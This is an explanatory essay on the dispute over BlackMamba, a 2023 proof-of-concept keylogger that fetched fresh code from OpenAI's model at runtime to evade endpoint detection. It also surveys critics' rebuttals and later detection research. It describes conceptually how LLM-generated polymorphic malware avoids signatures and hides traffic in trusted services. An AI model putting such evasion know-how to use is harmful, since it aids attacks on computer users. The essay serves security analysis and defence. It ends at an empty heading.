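# The debate over whether Jeff Sims's BlackMamba showed a real new threat

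## What BlackMamba did and why Jeff Sims and HYAS called it a new threat

BlackMamba is a keylogger, software that secretly records what a person types. Jeff Sims, then principal security engineer at the Canadian security company HYAS, built it in early 2023 as a proof of concept, meant to show that something can be done rather than attack anyone. The copy on a victim's computer would have contained no keylogging code. Each time the program ran, it requested that code from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write prose and computer code, and then ran what came back. HYAS (2023) announced BlackMamba on 7 March with a blog post and a white paper, and presented it as an illustration of what AI-based malware could do. The company called such programs a "new breed of malware" that existing defences could hardly detect. Rival researchers disputed this, and SentinelOne's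 *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* has the word "scareware" in its title.

The announcement came when security companies were already worried about ChatGPT and testing how it could be used in attacks. OpenAI, whose model BlackMamba used, had launched the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Hu's Reuters article *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), dated 6 January, recounted how the company had earlier used ChatGPT to create a whole attack, from the deceptive email to a program that takes an attacker's commands, and warned that it could help people with little skill. Recorded Future's *I, Chatbot* (2023) described ordinary criminals as a more immediate danger than governments.

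HYAS had a commercial reason for the research. Much malware depends on command and control (C2), the servers and channels through which an attacker sends it instructions or code. HYAS was founded in 2015 and had raised money from Microsoft's venture fund. Its business was mapping those servers and cutting malware off from them, which one of its slide decks promised would "render malware inert". Malware with no such server to call would evade that product. In *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity*, an article from later in 2023, HYAS gave this as a motive for the research, asking what data it would need to detect malware that "doesn't communicate with C2". The research was also an advertisement, as security companies' research often is.

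(HYAS no longer exists as a separate company: Silent Push (2025), another security firm, announced in December 2025 that it had bought it. Sims has stayed with the subject. In a 2025 conference talk, Sims (2025), in *The Apex Adversary*, placed BlackMamba at the start of a line of AI-driven malware and gave his job as senior staff data scientist.)

### How the program worked

Security software recognises malware in two broad ways. Signature detection matches a program's bytes against those of known samples. Malware authors have long used polymorphic malware to evade it. Such malware changes its code between copies or runs while doing the same thing, so a signature from one sample does not match the next. Behavioural detection looks at what a program does, whatever its code looks like. BlackMamba had to get past endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor individual computers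 and flag or block activity that looks malicious.

HYAS's blog post *New Threats Emerging* described BlackMamba's design as combining two ideas. One was to eliminate the command-and-control (C2) channel by automating the malware enough to work alone and sending the stolen data out through an ordinary service. The other was to have a language model write new malicious code each time, so that no two versions had to look alike.

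A victim first has to run the program. HYAS assumed the usual means of delivery, such as a link in an email, so BlackMamba didn't make the break-in any easier. Once started, the program sends a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, over the internet to OpenAI's model through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests. The model returns code for a keylogger, which the program runs inside itself. This malicious code stays in the computer's working memory and is never saved to disk, where a file scanner would look for it. The keylogger collects usernames, passwords, card numbers and anything else the victim types, and the program posts them to a channel the attacker controls on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service. Each time the program starts, the model writes the keylogger again.

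In the body of its post, HYAS wrote that BlackMamba worked without any C2 infrastructure "to deliver or verify the malicious keylogger functionality". This is a fairly narrow claim. The attacker's own server no longer sends malicious code to the victim, because OpenAI's service supplies it, but the attacker still receives data through Teams. By the end of the post, HYAS was making the broader claim of "eliminating C2 communication". It did not dwell on the drawback that an attacker with no way to send instructions cannot redirect the program once it is running.

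The word "verify" marks the difference between BlackMamba and a demonstration from seven weeks earlier. On 17 January, as The Stack reported, Eran Shimony and Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk described malware that queried ChatGPT from the victim's machine, periodically requesting new code to do things such as encrypt files or survive a restart. A language model can return code that does not work, and it cannot test the code on the victim's computer, so CyberArk used a C2 server to check it. ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* described the procedure for file encryption, the core of ransomware. The malware gets an encryption routine from the model and uses it to produce a test file, which the C2 server checks. If the check succeeds, the server tells the malware to encrypt the real files. If it fails, the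 malware asks the model again.

The idea of malware that has a language model write its code on the spot was in print before Sims published. Shimony had also made the argument about signatures, telling ITPro that with polymorphic malware "you can't really sign them". CyberArk's version was more general than BlackMamba. CSO Online, comparing them in June, described CyberArk's as a template for many kinds of malware, including ransomware, whereas BlackMamba did one job. Sims's addition was to remove the attacker's server, both as a source of code and as a way to check whether the code worked. Much of BlackMamba's claim to be new rests on that removal, so the exact meaning of "no C2" is important.

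### The case for calling it new

Sims told VPNOverview, a site that covers online privacy and security, that BlackMamba "represents a shift in malware design and deployment".

A signature can only match something that recurs. The part of BlackMamba that recurs is a small program that contacts a well-known web service, as many legitimate programs do. The harmful part exists only in memory and is different each time. Older polymorphic malware also changed its appearance, and HYAS acknowledged that it "has been around for years", but Sims's program starts out without the malicious code in any form. Sims thought the approach would work for much more than keylogging, and that one program could carry "a whole host of post-exploitation capabilities" (things an attacker does after getting in), stored as harmless-looking prompts until a model turned them into code.

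Many defences check traffic against lists of bad addresses, or flag an office computer that contacts an unfamiliar server. BlackMamba contacts OpenAI, whose API HYAS described as "high-reputation", and Microsoft Teams, which many organisations use all day and could not easily block. The connection to Teams is encrypted, so a device that inspects network traffic has trouble seeing that the messages contain stolen passwords. This was uncomfortable for HYAS, whose product depended on knowing the attackers' servers. Hiding traffic in a trusted service had some precedent. In its January article on CyberArk, The Stack recalled that affiliates of the DarkSide ransomware group had probably hidden their C2 traffic inside the workplace chat service Slack. Those attackers still ran a C2 system, though, while BlackMamba fetched its code without one.

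New code alone does not defeat a product that detects malware by its behaviour. HYAS argued that such products do not really judge actions one at a time but rely on models of what attacks look like, which can miss unfamiliar patterns. An attacker can therefore evade detection by combining behaviours that are each "typically highly detectable" in an unusual way. HYAS added that most automated controls are claimed to stop novel behaviour but "in practice, this is very rarely the case", though it gave no figures. Its argument is a reasonable hypothesis about how a detection product might fail, and it could be tested by running the combination against many products and recording which ones fail to detect it.

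HYAS then made a broader claim that BlackMamba did not support. It wrote that attacks with AI "at the helm" may be faster than a human attacker's and use quite different methods. But Sims himself decided that BlackMamba would log keystrokes and send them to Teams, and the model only wrote the code. He acknowledged the human role when he told CSO Online that the limits of the polymorphism depended on the "prompt engineer's creativity" and the quality of the model's training data. A second HYAS demonstration, EyeSpy, released that August, was meant to choose targets and methods itself. HYAS often writes about the two programs together, so readers can easily credit BlackMamba with EyeSpy's more alarming abilities.

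### The test, and what HYAS concluded from it

The blog post has only one sentence of evidence that BlackMamba could escape detection. HYAS tested it against "an industry leading EDR which will remain nameless, many times", and reported "zero alerts or detections". HYAS did not specify in the post how many tests it ran, how the product was configured, or whether anyone examined what it had recorded without raising an alert.

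Testing a version of the same keylogger with fixed code against the same product would have helped more than any of these. If the product had flagged the fixed version but missed the changing one, that would have been good evidence that the language model made the difference. If it had missed both, that would have meant the product was poor at catching small keyloggers of this kind, whoever wrote them. HYAS reported no such test in the post, so the published result shows that one product missed one program but doesn't establish why.

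HYAS concluded from this that malware like BlackMamba is "virtually undetectable by today's predictive security solutions". That is a lot to generalise from a single product to a whole class. The word "predictive" narrows the claim somewhat, to automated products that infer malice from patterns, and leaves room for human investigators. Sims evidently thought they might detect such malware. He told VPNOverview readers that the best defence for the moment was awareness, so that an organisation's "human hunt teams" could look out for this sort of activity while the automated tools caught up.

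The design also has weaknesses that bear directly on the claim that it was new. A language model can return code that fails. CyberArk had used a C2 server to solve this problem, so when Sims dropped the server, he also dropped the outside check on the model's code. An attacker might tolerate failures in a keylogger, which can still work on a later run. They would be harder to tolerate in ransomware, where a faulty encryption routine may destroy the files for which the attacker hopes to be paid. A more basic problem is that if the program has to carry a written request for a keylogger, that request stays the same from run to run, and a defender can search for it. Sims told VPNOverview that he expected attackers to disguise the prompts. That may well work against a simple search, but attackers still have to hide fixed malicious content inside a program, an old problem for them and for defenders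 that the language model does not remove.

HYAS said later in 2023 that neither BlackMamba nor EyeSpy was "a complete solution". The company wrote that it had built enough to understand the mechanics but, with the leak of the US National Security Agency's attack tool EternalBlue in mind, had stopped short of anything worth stealing. Yet in the same article HYAS described EyeSpy as able to infiltrate "every single EDR" on the planet. HYAS also wrote on the download page for its *BlackMamba Research Whitepaper* that the program "bypasses EDR intervention entirely", though the test in the blog post covered only one product.

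### How the press carried the claim

Two trade publications that covered BlackMamba in its first week had already published similar warnings in January, prompted by CyberArk's work. Dark Reading ran *ChatGPT Could Create Polymorphic Malware Wave, Researchers Warn* (2023), and two days later eSecurity Planet ran *ChatGPT's Dark Side*, whose full title referred to "an endless supply" of polymorphic malware.

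Dark Reading published *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) on 8 March. The headline referred to modern EDR security as a whole, although HYAS had tested only one unnamed product, and the line beneath it warned that such malware "will force a reinvention of security automation". The article did say that BlackMamba was a proof of concept and that HYAS had not identified the product. It also slightly misreported the result. HYAS had written that it ran the test many times with no alerts, but Dark Reading described the attack as "often resulting in zero alerts", which suggests that some runs did produce alerts. One of the article's milder statements came from HYAS itself, whose researchers were quoted as saying that the technique made it "difficult for EDR to intervene", a much weaker claim than that the attack was undetectable and closer to what a single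 test could support.

Two days later, Goldman (2023) covered BlackMamba for eSecurity Planet under a more careful headline, *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection*. But the article's second sentence ranked BlackMamba among exploits that "can evade even the most sophisticated cybersecurity products", though nobody outside HYAS could know how sophisticated the tested product was. Goldman also set the demonstration beside real intrusions, including a suspected Chinese campaign against network appliances and a ransomware group that was disabling EDR tools, and called it a vivid proof of CyberArk's warning. Goldman noted that the HYAS researchers were on the defenders' side, but a hurried reader could easily have concluded that BlackMamba was one more attack in circulation.

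Neither article quoted a sceptic, and Dark Reading quoted nobody outside HYAS. Neither discussed whether an ordinary keylogger, with fixed code, would have got past the same product. Both repeated the blog post's strongest claim, that such malware was "virtually undetectable", without challenging it.

The wording remained nearly as strong as the story spread. *ChatGPT Can Generate Mutating Malware That Evades Modern Security Techniques*, a later Tom's Hardware article for a general computing audience, described polymorphic malware from ChatGPT as "almost impossible to catch" with EDR. On 6 June, three months after the announcement, CSO Online quoted an outsider with some doubts, Mackenzie Jackson of the security company GitGuardian. Jackson called the malware that people could trick ChatGPT into producing "far from ground-breaking", but expected that to change as the models improved. The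 comment was about such malware in general, not BlackMamba in particular.

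## Why other security researchers disagreed, and how Sims and HYAS answered

The first rebuttals came within ten days of the announcement. SentinelOne, which sells endpoint security software, released a video on 16 March 2023 in which its product stopped a similar program, and its "scareware" post was online by the next day. On 23 March, Matt Holland (2023) published *The Brass Tacks of AI and Cybersecurity*, a longer attack on HYAS's conclusions with thirteen named contributors. Holland is the founder and chief executive of Field Effect, which monitors its customers' computers and networks. He had worked for the Canadian intelligence agency CSE and then co-founded a firm that built hacking tools for allied governments. He wrote the piece because Dark Reading's article kept appearing in his LinkedIn feed. He claimed that AI would have "little to no impact on malware detectability" for the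 foreseeable future, which went further than saying that HYAS had overstated a test.

### Old techniques in a new arrangement

SentinelOne found a precedent for each part of BlackMamba. Attackers had already hidden their traffic in trusted cloud services such as Dropbox, Pastebin and Amazon's AWS. They had long kept malicious code in memory to avoid products that watch the disk. Polymorphic malware had already helped push the industry away from traditional antivirus programs. Holland's examples were Conficker, a worm that was spreading in 2009, and the spyware FinFisher in 2018. A colleague of his had built a polymorphic system in 2009, along with a large automated set-up to check that the altered programs still worked, the kind of check BlackMamba lacked.

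IBM's researchers made the same complaint a year later. In 2024 Matthew Kosinski, in *Forget the fearmongering. To fight AI-generated malware, focus on cybersecurity fundamentals*, quoted Kevin Henson, who leads malware reverse engineering at the company's X-Force security group. "The concepts presented with BlackMamba and EyeSpy are not new," Henson said. He pointed to malware authors who use metaprogramming, in which software generates parts of a program's code, to get different patterns every time they compile. (The security researcher Marcus Hutchins had objected to CyberArk's demonstration before BlackMamba appeared.)

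HYAS did not contest the history, but argued in *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity* that generative AI is "supercharging" the ability of polymorphic malware to get past defences. That could be true, but the company offered no measurement of the increase. An obvious test would have been to run BlackMamba and an older code-altering tool against the same products and compare how often each got through.

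BlackMamba's individual parts had closer precedents than their combination did. Holland wrote that existing tools for disguising code "accomplish functionally the same thing as BlackMamba", but noted that they typically do this on a server, before the code reaches the victim. BlackMamba did it on the victim's machine, with a model that the attacker did not have to build or run. Writing for Field Effect, Holland called this "one of the most interesting things I've read about in a while", but he thought it was the part of the project least relevant to whether malware succeeds. So he accepted that the engineering was new but denied that it amounted to a new threat.

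An old technique can still work, and a list of BlackMamba's predecessors doesn't show that current products detect it. SentinelOne asserted that they do, saying that it and a number of other vendors could see what happens in memory, and that hiding code there "will not evade a good endpoint security solution". That claim depends heavily on the word "good", because the same post allowed that some vendors would have to catch up if they had not already done so. If HYAS tested one of those vendors' products, its result and SentinelOne's argument are both correct.

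Henson's second argument, which has held up less well, was that code from a language model would be less complex than a human's because the model learned from existing data. By September 2025, Holland was reporting in the third part of his series, Field Effect's *The Brass Tacks of AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), that his developers had had good results with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and that he expected such tools to multiply what a good developer could produce. But Henson's point about history doesn't depend on the quality of the code, and neither does the more serious objection, which concerns behaviour.

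### Why new code need not hide old behaviour

Holland described malware as a set of techniques combined for a harmful purpose. The techniques make it both malicious and detectable, and he treated the code around them as noise.

A keylogger, for example, can record what someone types into other programs only by capturing the keystrokes as they pass through the operating system, and there are a limited number of ways to do that. Holland thought defenders knew most of them, though he admitted there were probably some he did not know. A language model can rename everything in the code, reorder it and change its style so that it matches no stored signature. But when the program runs, it still has to capture keystrokes in one of those ways, which leaves signs that a security product can watch for. Once a vendor has built a detection for the technique, rewriting the code does not help the keylogger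 avoid it.

Holland compared the malware to an aeroplane, with its techniques as the wings. Someone can repaint the plane, enlarge its wings and change its landing gear, but anyone who looks at it will still see wings and recognise a plane. Ben Shipley, an IBM threat analyst whom Kosinski quoted, likewise said that malware written by AI or by a person "is still going to behave like malware".

HYAS had tried to meet this objection in advance by arguing that an unusual combination of suspicious actions might go undetected. Holland replied that no mixture or ordering of techniques should fool a product whose makers have any experience of attacking systems. He also said that a vendor should rethink its product if changes in when the malware acts could fool it. But he added that not every EDR team has that experience and not every EDR is equal. His argument describes how a well-made product works,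 while HYAS's claim was about the products that organisations actually have, and his argument leaves open how many of those are well made.

Holland's account of why EDR is hard to build also supports HYAS more than he acknowledged. Legitimate software sometimes uses the same techniques as malware, which he called probably the most irritating part of the job. Watching for techniques also takes computing power, and vendors have to keep false alarms down, so a product might notice that a program is reading keystrokes and still raise no alert. Holland was right that polymorphism causes none of these difficulties. But he gave them as the reason why matching known patterns in files and memory is "still quite valuable", and rewriting the code on every run weakens that kind of matching. The defender therefore loses something even if behavioural detection works as well as before.

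Field Effect also listed traces that BlackMamba should leave in real use, and said that even the most basic EDR would detect or block them. One is the connection to the language model. Holland conceded that this was "noteworthy" but not a definitive sign, since many harmless programs make the same connection. Other traces depend on how the attacker packages the malware. If it runs through the Python interpreter, the interpreter's network traffic will differ from its usual pattern on that machine. If it is a standalone program, a file without a verified publisher's signature will be connecting to the internet.

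The list also included keystroke capture, "assuming the EDR detects the technique", but HYAS's test had put that assumption in doubt. Holland's objection about delivery was stronger. HYAS had assumed that the victim would somehow receive and start the program, and he objected that this skipped the hard part, where an attacker raises the most suspicion. Defenders commonly start by checking whether a file is unsigned, new to the computer or never seen anywhere before, and the code a program later fetches from a model doesn't change the results of those checks.

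Most of these signs are weak by themselves, so a defender has to combine them. Later critics have added more signs. In his conference talk *Agentic AI Malware*, Candid Wüest (2025) grouped BlackMamba with other programs that get an AI model to rewrite their code. Wüest, who has worked in security for more than 25 years, including at Symantec, thought the result was similar to what attackers already got from malware toolkits. He concluded that the small starting program remains detectable, that detection by behaviour and reputation works, and that "too much variation is suspicious again".

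In 2025, Holland believed that his own prediction had held up. In Field Effect's third instalment, he acknowledged that attackers were by then generating malware rapidly, but argued that large numbers of variants had little effect when the operating system forces them all to use the same techniques. His assessment covered only malware, and in the same post he was alarmed about the use of AI to work backwards from a vendor's security patch to an attack on machines that have not yet installed it. He speculated that this could soon take less than a day.

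### What the test left out

HYAS's evidence was that a single unnamed product raised no alert. Holland asked which licence HYAS had used and which features were switched on, because some vendors charge extra for full protection, and some restrict their trial versions because they suspect malware authors of testing against them. He also asked whether the product was up to date, and whether the test machine was set up in a way that makes some products suspend some of their functions.

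An EDR product sends records to a central server, where analysts and software look for anything odd, so a lack of alerts on the computer does not mean that the product recorded nothing. Field Effect sells this sort of monitoring, and Holland had an interest in stressing it, but the distinction is real. HYAS had reported on alerts and detections, but an investigator going through the same product's records might still have found the keylogger.

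He also asked how the program had been started. If a tester launched it and approved administrator rights, the product may have treated everything that followed as the actions of a legitimate user or a programmer at work. The result would then have depended more on trust already established on the machine than on AI.

Holland's last question was how the product responded to the original handwritten keylogger, the missing comparison described above. He suspected that the language model had made no difference. He guessed that the product did not recognise the keylogging technique at all, or was out of date or only partly licensed, or that HYAS had overlooked the data going to the server. He admitted that he had no evidence and called this a "gut feeling". He was more confident that a test on one product in an unknown configuration could not support the phrase "virtually undetectable". He thought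 HYAS had shown that its method would defeat static scanning, which he considered the state of the art twenty years earlier.

HYAS mentioned the test again later in 2023, in *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity*, but did not answer any of these criticisms. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because HYAS withheld the product's name.

SentinelOne did publish its own test, in the video from 16 March. SentinelOne (2023) had ChatGPT write a keylogger and code that deletes Windows' built-in backup copies, as ransomware often does. Its staff copied the result into a file by hand, packaged it as an ordinary program and ran it. SentinelOne's product detected the program and shut it down. The company commented that "malicious code is malicious code."

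SentinelOne's test is weaker evidence than it looks. The program in the video carried its malicious code with it when it started, whereas BlackMamba fetched its code only once it was running, and HYAS said this feature made the difference. The backup-removing code may also have triggered the detection, since deleting backups is a well-known warning sign, and SentinelOne did not report a run with the keylogger alone. Like HYAS, SentinelOne chose the product, built the sample and announced the result itself. The two tests do not contradict each other, since they used different programs and, as far as anyone outside HYAS knows, different products.

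IBM's sceptics relied on expert judgement. Ruben Boonen works for the IBM team that attacks clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses. He told Kosinski that he had looked at the technical details and did not think BlackMamba or EyeSpy would have any success in that work. His experience of breaking into defended networks makes his opinion useful, but he did not describe trying either program.

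One of Wüest's slides from 2025 reads "Undetected ≠ Undetectable", which fairly summarizes the flaw in HYAS's inference. SentinelOne's one detection likewise does not show that products in general would catch such a program.

Holland objected to the conclusions and the reporting, but he liked the project itself. In the Field Effect post he called it "actually pretty damn cool" and urged the team to keep going, since research that really pushed the limits of EDR would force the whole industry to improve.

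### Commercial interests on both sides

Holland worried that inaccurate claims about AI would lead to fearmongering that "disproportionately favors cybersecurity vendors, and not the customer". Kosinski wrote more bluntly that many experts regarded talk of AI malware as a mix of speculation and "more than a little marketing". By then HYAS had produced a second program.

HYAS announced EyeSpy in August 2023. *Introducing EyeSpy* described malware that looks over the software on a computer, picks out whatever would be most useful to spy on, and has a language model write code to do it. The malware then checks the code and repairs any errors. In the demonstration, it waited for the user to open an application such as Zoom, then produced code to record the microphone. The repair step dealt with BlackMamba's problem of faulty code. But Sims told VPNOverview that EyeSpy was "a whole different animal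 than BlackMamba" and that the two had only the GPT-based polymorphism in common, so EyeSpy's abilities did not answer the objections to the earlier test.

HYAS used the research to promote its products in a press release on 2 August. The company said it was speeding up work on technology to counter this class of malware, so that the three products it named would give "the superb protection that the market urgently needs". The release quoted an analyst who had seen a demonstration and called the program a nightmare scenario come true. It also quoted Todd Graham, managing partner of Microsoft's venture fund M12, who said, "There is no doubt this is the next threat landscape". The release did not mention that M12 had invested in HYAS.

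HYAS's claims also grew. Its introduction to EyeSpy said the program would be very difficult for modern security tools to detect. *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity* later made the company's claim about every EDR product in the world, and about XDR products too, which extend the same kind of monitoring beyond individual computers to networks and cloud services. Neither text reports a test of EyeSpy against any product. Nobody could have tested it against all of them, so the broader claim is better read as advertising than as a finding.

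Boonen raised a more basic objection, telling Kosinski that he had not seen a demonstration in which AI "is enabling something that was not possible without it". This is a demanding standard, because a tool can matter a great deal by making a familiar attack cheaper or quicker. But he expected that if the models kept improving at the same rate, defenders would eventually have to take AI malware more seriously.

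HYAS defended the whole programme by arguing that defenders cannot wait for real AI-driven attacks before preparing. According to HYAS, building the two programs had shown it what data it would need to detect such attacks. It had deliberately left both incomplete, and with EyeSpy it held back anything that might serve as a "how-to manual". Outsiders therefore had to take the company's word for what the programs could do, although fear of misuse is a respectable reason to withhold code. *Future-Proofing Cybersecurity* also called HYAS's own service "the most effective protective DNS solution on the market" (DNS turns website names into network addresses, and a protective version blocks the dangerous ones).

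Sims seems never to have published a point-by-point reply to SentinelOne, Holland or IBM. The nearest thing is an interview with VPNOverview, apparently from late 2023, in which he described a "striking dichotomy" in the security field between those who shared his view and those who saw AI as "mere hype, fearmongering, or even snake oil". He said adversaries were adaptable and were already using advanced AI in their attacks.

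Holland does not fit that division. He wrote that his own company's data scientists had won him over to AI and that he found ChatGPT impressive. He disputed the conclusions drawn from one test, and someone who believes that AI will transform security can still ask which licence HYAS used. Sims did not return to the test in the slides for his 2025 talk. He pointed instead to LameHug, malware from that year which also queries a language model, and declared that the "first wave of AI-driven malware is here". His tone had at least become more measured, and in the abstract he described the talk as "not a call to panic".

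The critics also had products and services to sell. SentinelOne ended its post by inviting readers to request a demonstration of its products. Holland called Covalence, Field Effect's managed detection and response (MDR) service, "the most effective MDR offering on the planet." Companies that sell MDR monitor their customers' security for them. In an article that came with links to IBM's detection products, Kosinski cited IBM's own figures to argue that breaches cost less at companies that use AI for security.

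SentinelOne and Field Effect sold EDR, software that watches individual computers, so they had reason to assure customers that it could cope with threats like BlackMamba. HYAS sold a separate layer of defence and gained if customers believed that EDR was not enough. The two critics were not allies, though. In 2024, in the second part of Field Effect's *The Brass Tacks of AI and Cybersecurity*, Holland accused SentinelOne of "sensational messaging" of its own, over an article in which SentinelOne's chief executive had said that cybersecurity shouldn't require constant updates.

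## Whether malware that calls a language model can be detected

HYAS and SentinelOne each tested one product in 2023, which settled very little. Researchers have since published better evidence, though most studies cover only one part of the problem. Defenders can look for malware in stored files, in network connections, and in the behaviour of running programs. BlackMamba's design hid a lot in the file, less on the network and, if Holland was right, almost nothing in its behaviour.

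### The stored file

Each request to a commercial model has to include an API key, a long string that identifies which customer's account to charge. Malware like BlackMamba therefore needs a key as well as a prompt, and a defender can search for either if it is written into the program.

*LABScon25 Replay* describes a 2025 search for files containing the API keys that programs use to call language models. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, of SentinelOne's research arm SentinelLABS, searched a year of files on VirusTotal, which runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus engines. Each provider's keys have a recognisable structure (OpenAI's contain a fixed identifier in encoded form), so one rule can find any key from a given provider. The search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys.

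Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, attributes most of these to harmless leaks rather than malware. According to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, the researchers narrowed the list by focusing on samples with several keys, since a malware author might include spares. They also searched programs for text that looked like a prompt and had a language model judge whether each prompt was malicious.

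This led them to MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. It relied on an OpenAI interface that closed in late 2023, so SentinelOne concluded that it was written before then and was the earliest known malware of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. BlackMamba is probably older, because HYAS announced it a week before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, a review of such cases, judged it almost certainly a non-hostile experiment, partly because it also produced an analysis report on the malware it generated.

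The provider can also cancel the key, which stops every copy of the malware that relies on it from receiving code. OpenAI can close an account as soon as it learns what the account is for, whereas an attacker's own server stays up until someone finds it and persuades a hosting company to act. Relying on OpenAI therefore has a drawback for the attacker, although HYAS had presented the company's good reputation as an advantage.

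The hunt has limits as a defence. Specialists were searching old files, and a product that blocked every program containing a key would mostly block the work of careless developers. The hunt also missed any malware that nobody had uploaded or whose author had hidden the key and the prompt, and nobody can know how much of that exists. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* found that malware authors were still writing keys into their programs but warned that they might stop. However, an attacker who keeps the key on a private server again depends on a server, which Sims had removed from his design.

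In 2023 SentinelOne wrote that programs like BlackMamba "do not expose us to new risks from AI". Two years later its researchers said that malware which generates code as it runs creates "significant detection challenges for security teams" and that traditional signatures fail against it. Both statements can be true, because the company had been defending products that watch memory and behaviour, while the researchers were discussing signatures. But the researchers conceded a point to HYAS that SentinelOne's earlier "scareware" post had passed over quickly. HYAS was right that a signature for the keylogging code would be useless, though the file could still contain other things worth matching.

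*LLMalMorph* (2025) measured how much a model's rewriting helps malware evade file scanners. It used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to rewrite parts of the source code of ten real Windows malware programs, producing 618 variants. It then submitted these to VirusTotal, whose engines rely mainly on signatures and other checks of the file itself. The average share of engines raising an alarm fell from 72% to 41% for the simplest program and by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points for four others, but barely changed for the Conti ransomware. Some of the apparent evasion came from variants that no longer behaved like the original. Among Conti variants with lower detection rates, only about a fifth closely preserved the original's behaviour. A person also had to fix code that would not compile.

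In an earlier experiment, described in the survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce malware variants, including keyloggers. They tested 160 of the 211 variants that compiled against six antivirus products, and some products missed some of the keyloggers. *MalGEN* (2025) reported much lower detection for malware that models wrote from scratch, with a median of only three to five of more than 75 VirusTotal engines flagging each sample. A new program by a human author may also get past most file scanners at first, so the low detection rate is little evidence of what the model contributed.

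### The network connection

BlackMamba contacted no unfamiliar server, but the computer still had to look up the address of OpenAI's API. Security software can record which program asked for that address, even when encryption hides what the program then sends.

In March 2023, a program contacting a language model was a fairly good clue that it might be malware. ChatGPT was three months old, and few programs on an office computer had any reason to contact a model. Coding assistants, AI agents and many ordinary applications now do so routinely. The internet security company Akamai describes such traffic as increasingly normal and notes that organisations often let it out without inspecting it. Defenders now learn more from identifying which program is calling a model than from detecting the call itself.

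Elastic has published a detection rule built on this idea, *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints*. It raises an alert when a scripting tool, or a program that runs from an unusual folder and lacks a trusted publisher's signature, looks up any of more than a hundred addresses belonging to AI services. The rule exempts common browsers and some trusted publishers. Elastic created it in September 2025 and was still updating it in October 2026. It can also run on records collected by other companies' products, including SentinelOne's.

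The rule would probably have flagged BlackMamba in either of the forms Field Effect expected, a Python script or an unsigned program. But Elastic rates the rule's severity as only medium and lists trusted applications as a source of false alarms, so an analyst has to look at what else the program did. On a developer's machine, where scripts call models constantly, the alert might get little attention.

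Blocking access to the model is simpler where an organisation can tolerate it. In *Living Off the LLM*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) identified the remote API as BlackMamba's main limitation, because a network defence or a list of forbidden addresses could block access to it. Recorded Future recommends allowing only approved model providers. That leaves a gap, since an organisation whose staff use OpenAI's services can hardly block OpenAI everywhere, though it can restrict which machines and programs may connect.

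Akamai also found malware that imitated this traffic but apparently did not use a model. It was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker run commands, steal files and take screenshots. It exchanged data with its C2 server through a web address with the same path that many AI services use for chat requests. Akamai suspected that the attackers wanted the connection to look legitimate to a network administrator.

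The disguise was poor because the malware's requests contained only a block of encoded text, whereas a normal request includes a key, the name of a model and a list of messages. Akamai compared the malware's requests with its customers' traffic to 151 endpoints of the same kind and found that all the genuine conversations broadly resembled one another. VirusTotal had already marked the file as malicious. An organisation that can read its own outgoing traffic could catch this malware by checking the format of requests, but the same check would miss BlackMamba because its requests to OpenAI were genuine.

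The model's provider can read the malware's requests, which usually can't be read on the victim's network. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) tested a way to use this access. An organisation plants hidden markers in its documents, and the provider checks for them in what people and programs send to its model. In an experiment with ransomware directed by a language model, a stand-in for the provider detected a marker and refused all later requests, which stopped the remaining stages of the attack. The method depends on malware sending the victim's files to the model. BlackMamba sent only its request for a keylogger, so a provider would have had to recognise that request instead.

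### Behaviour on the machine

Holland argued that new code would not hide a keylogger's familiar behaviour. No one appears to have tested this publicly since 2023 by running hand-written and model-written versions of the same malware against the same commercial EDR products.

The closest study comes from a university group in Italy. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) further trained four small open-weight models on real malicious scripts for PowerShell, Windows' command language. They then gave the models written descriptions of scripts held back from training and asked for code. They ran each original script and its model-written counterpart on separate copies of the same virtual Windows machine, replaying recorded keystrokes so that any keyloggers would have something to capture. They compared the two using 198 public rules for detecting malicious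 activity in the computer's logs.

For each pair, they divided the number of rules that both versions triggered by the number that either one triggered. With the best of the four models, the median was 84.5%, and the two versions triggered exactly the same rules in 48.4% of pairs. With the weakest model, 30.8% of pairs matched exactly. The two versions typically differed by a single rule, even though the text of the code often differed considerably from the original.

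This supports Holland, but less firmly than the percentages suggest. Nearly half of the test set consisted of one-line commands, which a model has little room to vary. The researchers also asked the models to reproduce a described behaviour, not to avoid detection. They switched off the machine's security features so that everything would run, and said they were not testing whether the scripts could evade EDR. A rule that fires in a laboratory log may be one that a vendor has turned down because it causes too many false alarms.

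In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had language models write detection rules from reports of what malware did when it ran. They found that these rules held up much better than standard file-based methods as malware changed over time. This gives some indirect support to Holland's argument, though they studied changes in malware generally, not code that a model rewrites on each run.

A model can do more than rewrite code. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research program in which a model directs the whole attack and picks out only the most valuable files. Ordinary ransomware encrypts everything it can reach, which produces bursts of disk activity that security software can recognise. This program completed an attack without those bursts or the usual spikes in processor activity. The comparison with a repainted aeroplane doesn't fit this case, because the program's behaviour had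 changed. A human could also write selective ransomware. The researchers measured the machine's activity but did not report that any EDR product had missed the attack. They suggested watching access to sensitive files and planting decoy files that no legitimate user would open.

BlackMamba had no such freedom, since Sims had fixed its task in advance.

### Malware that runs its own model

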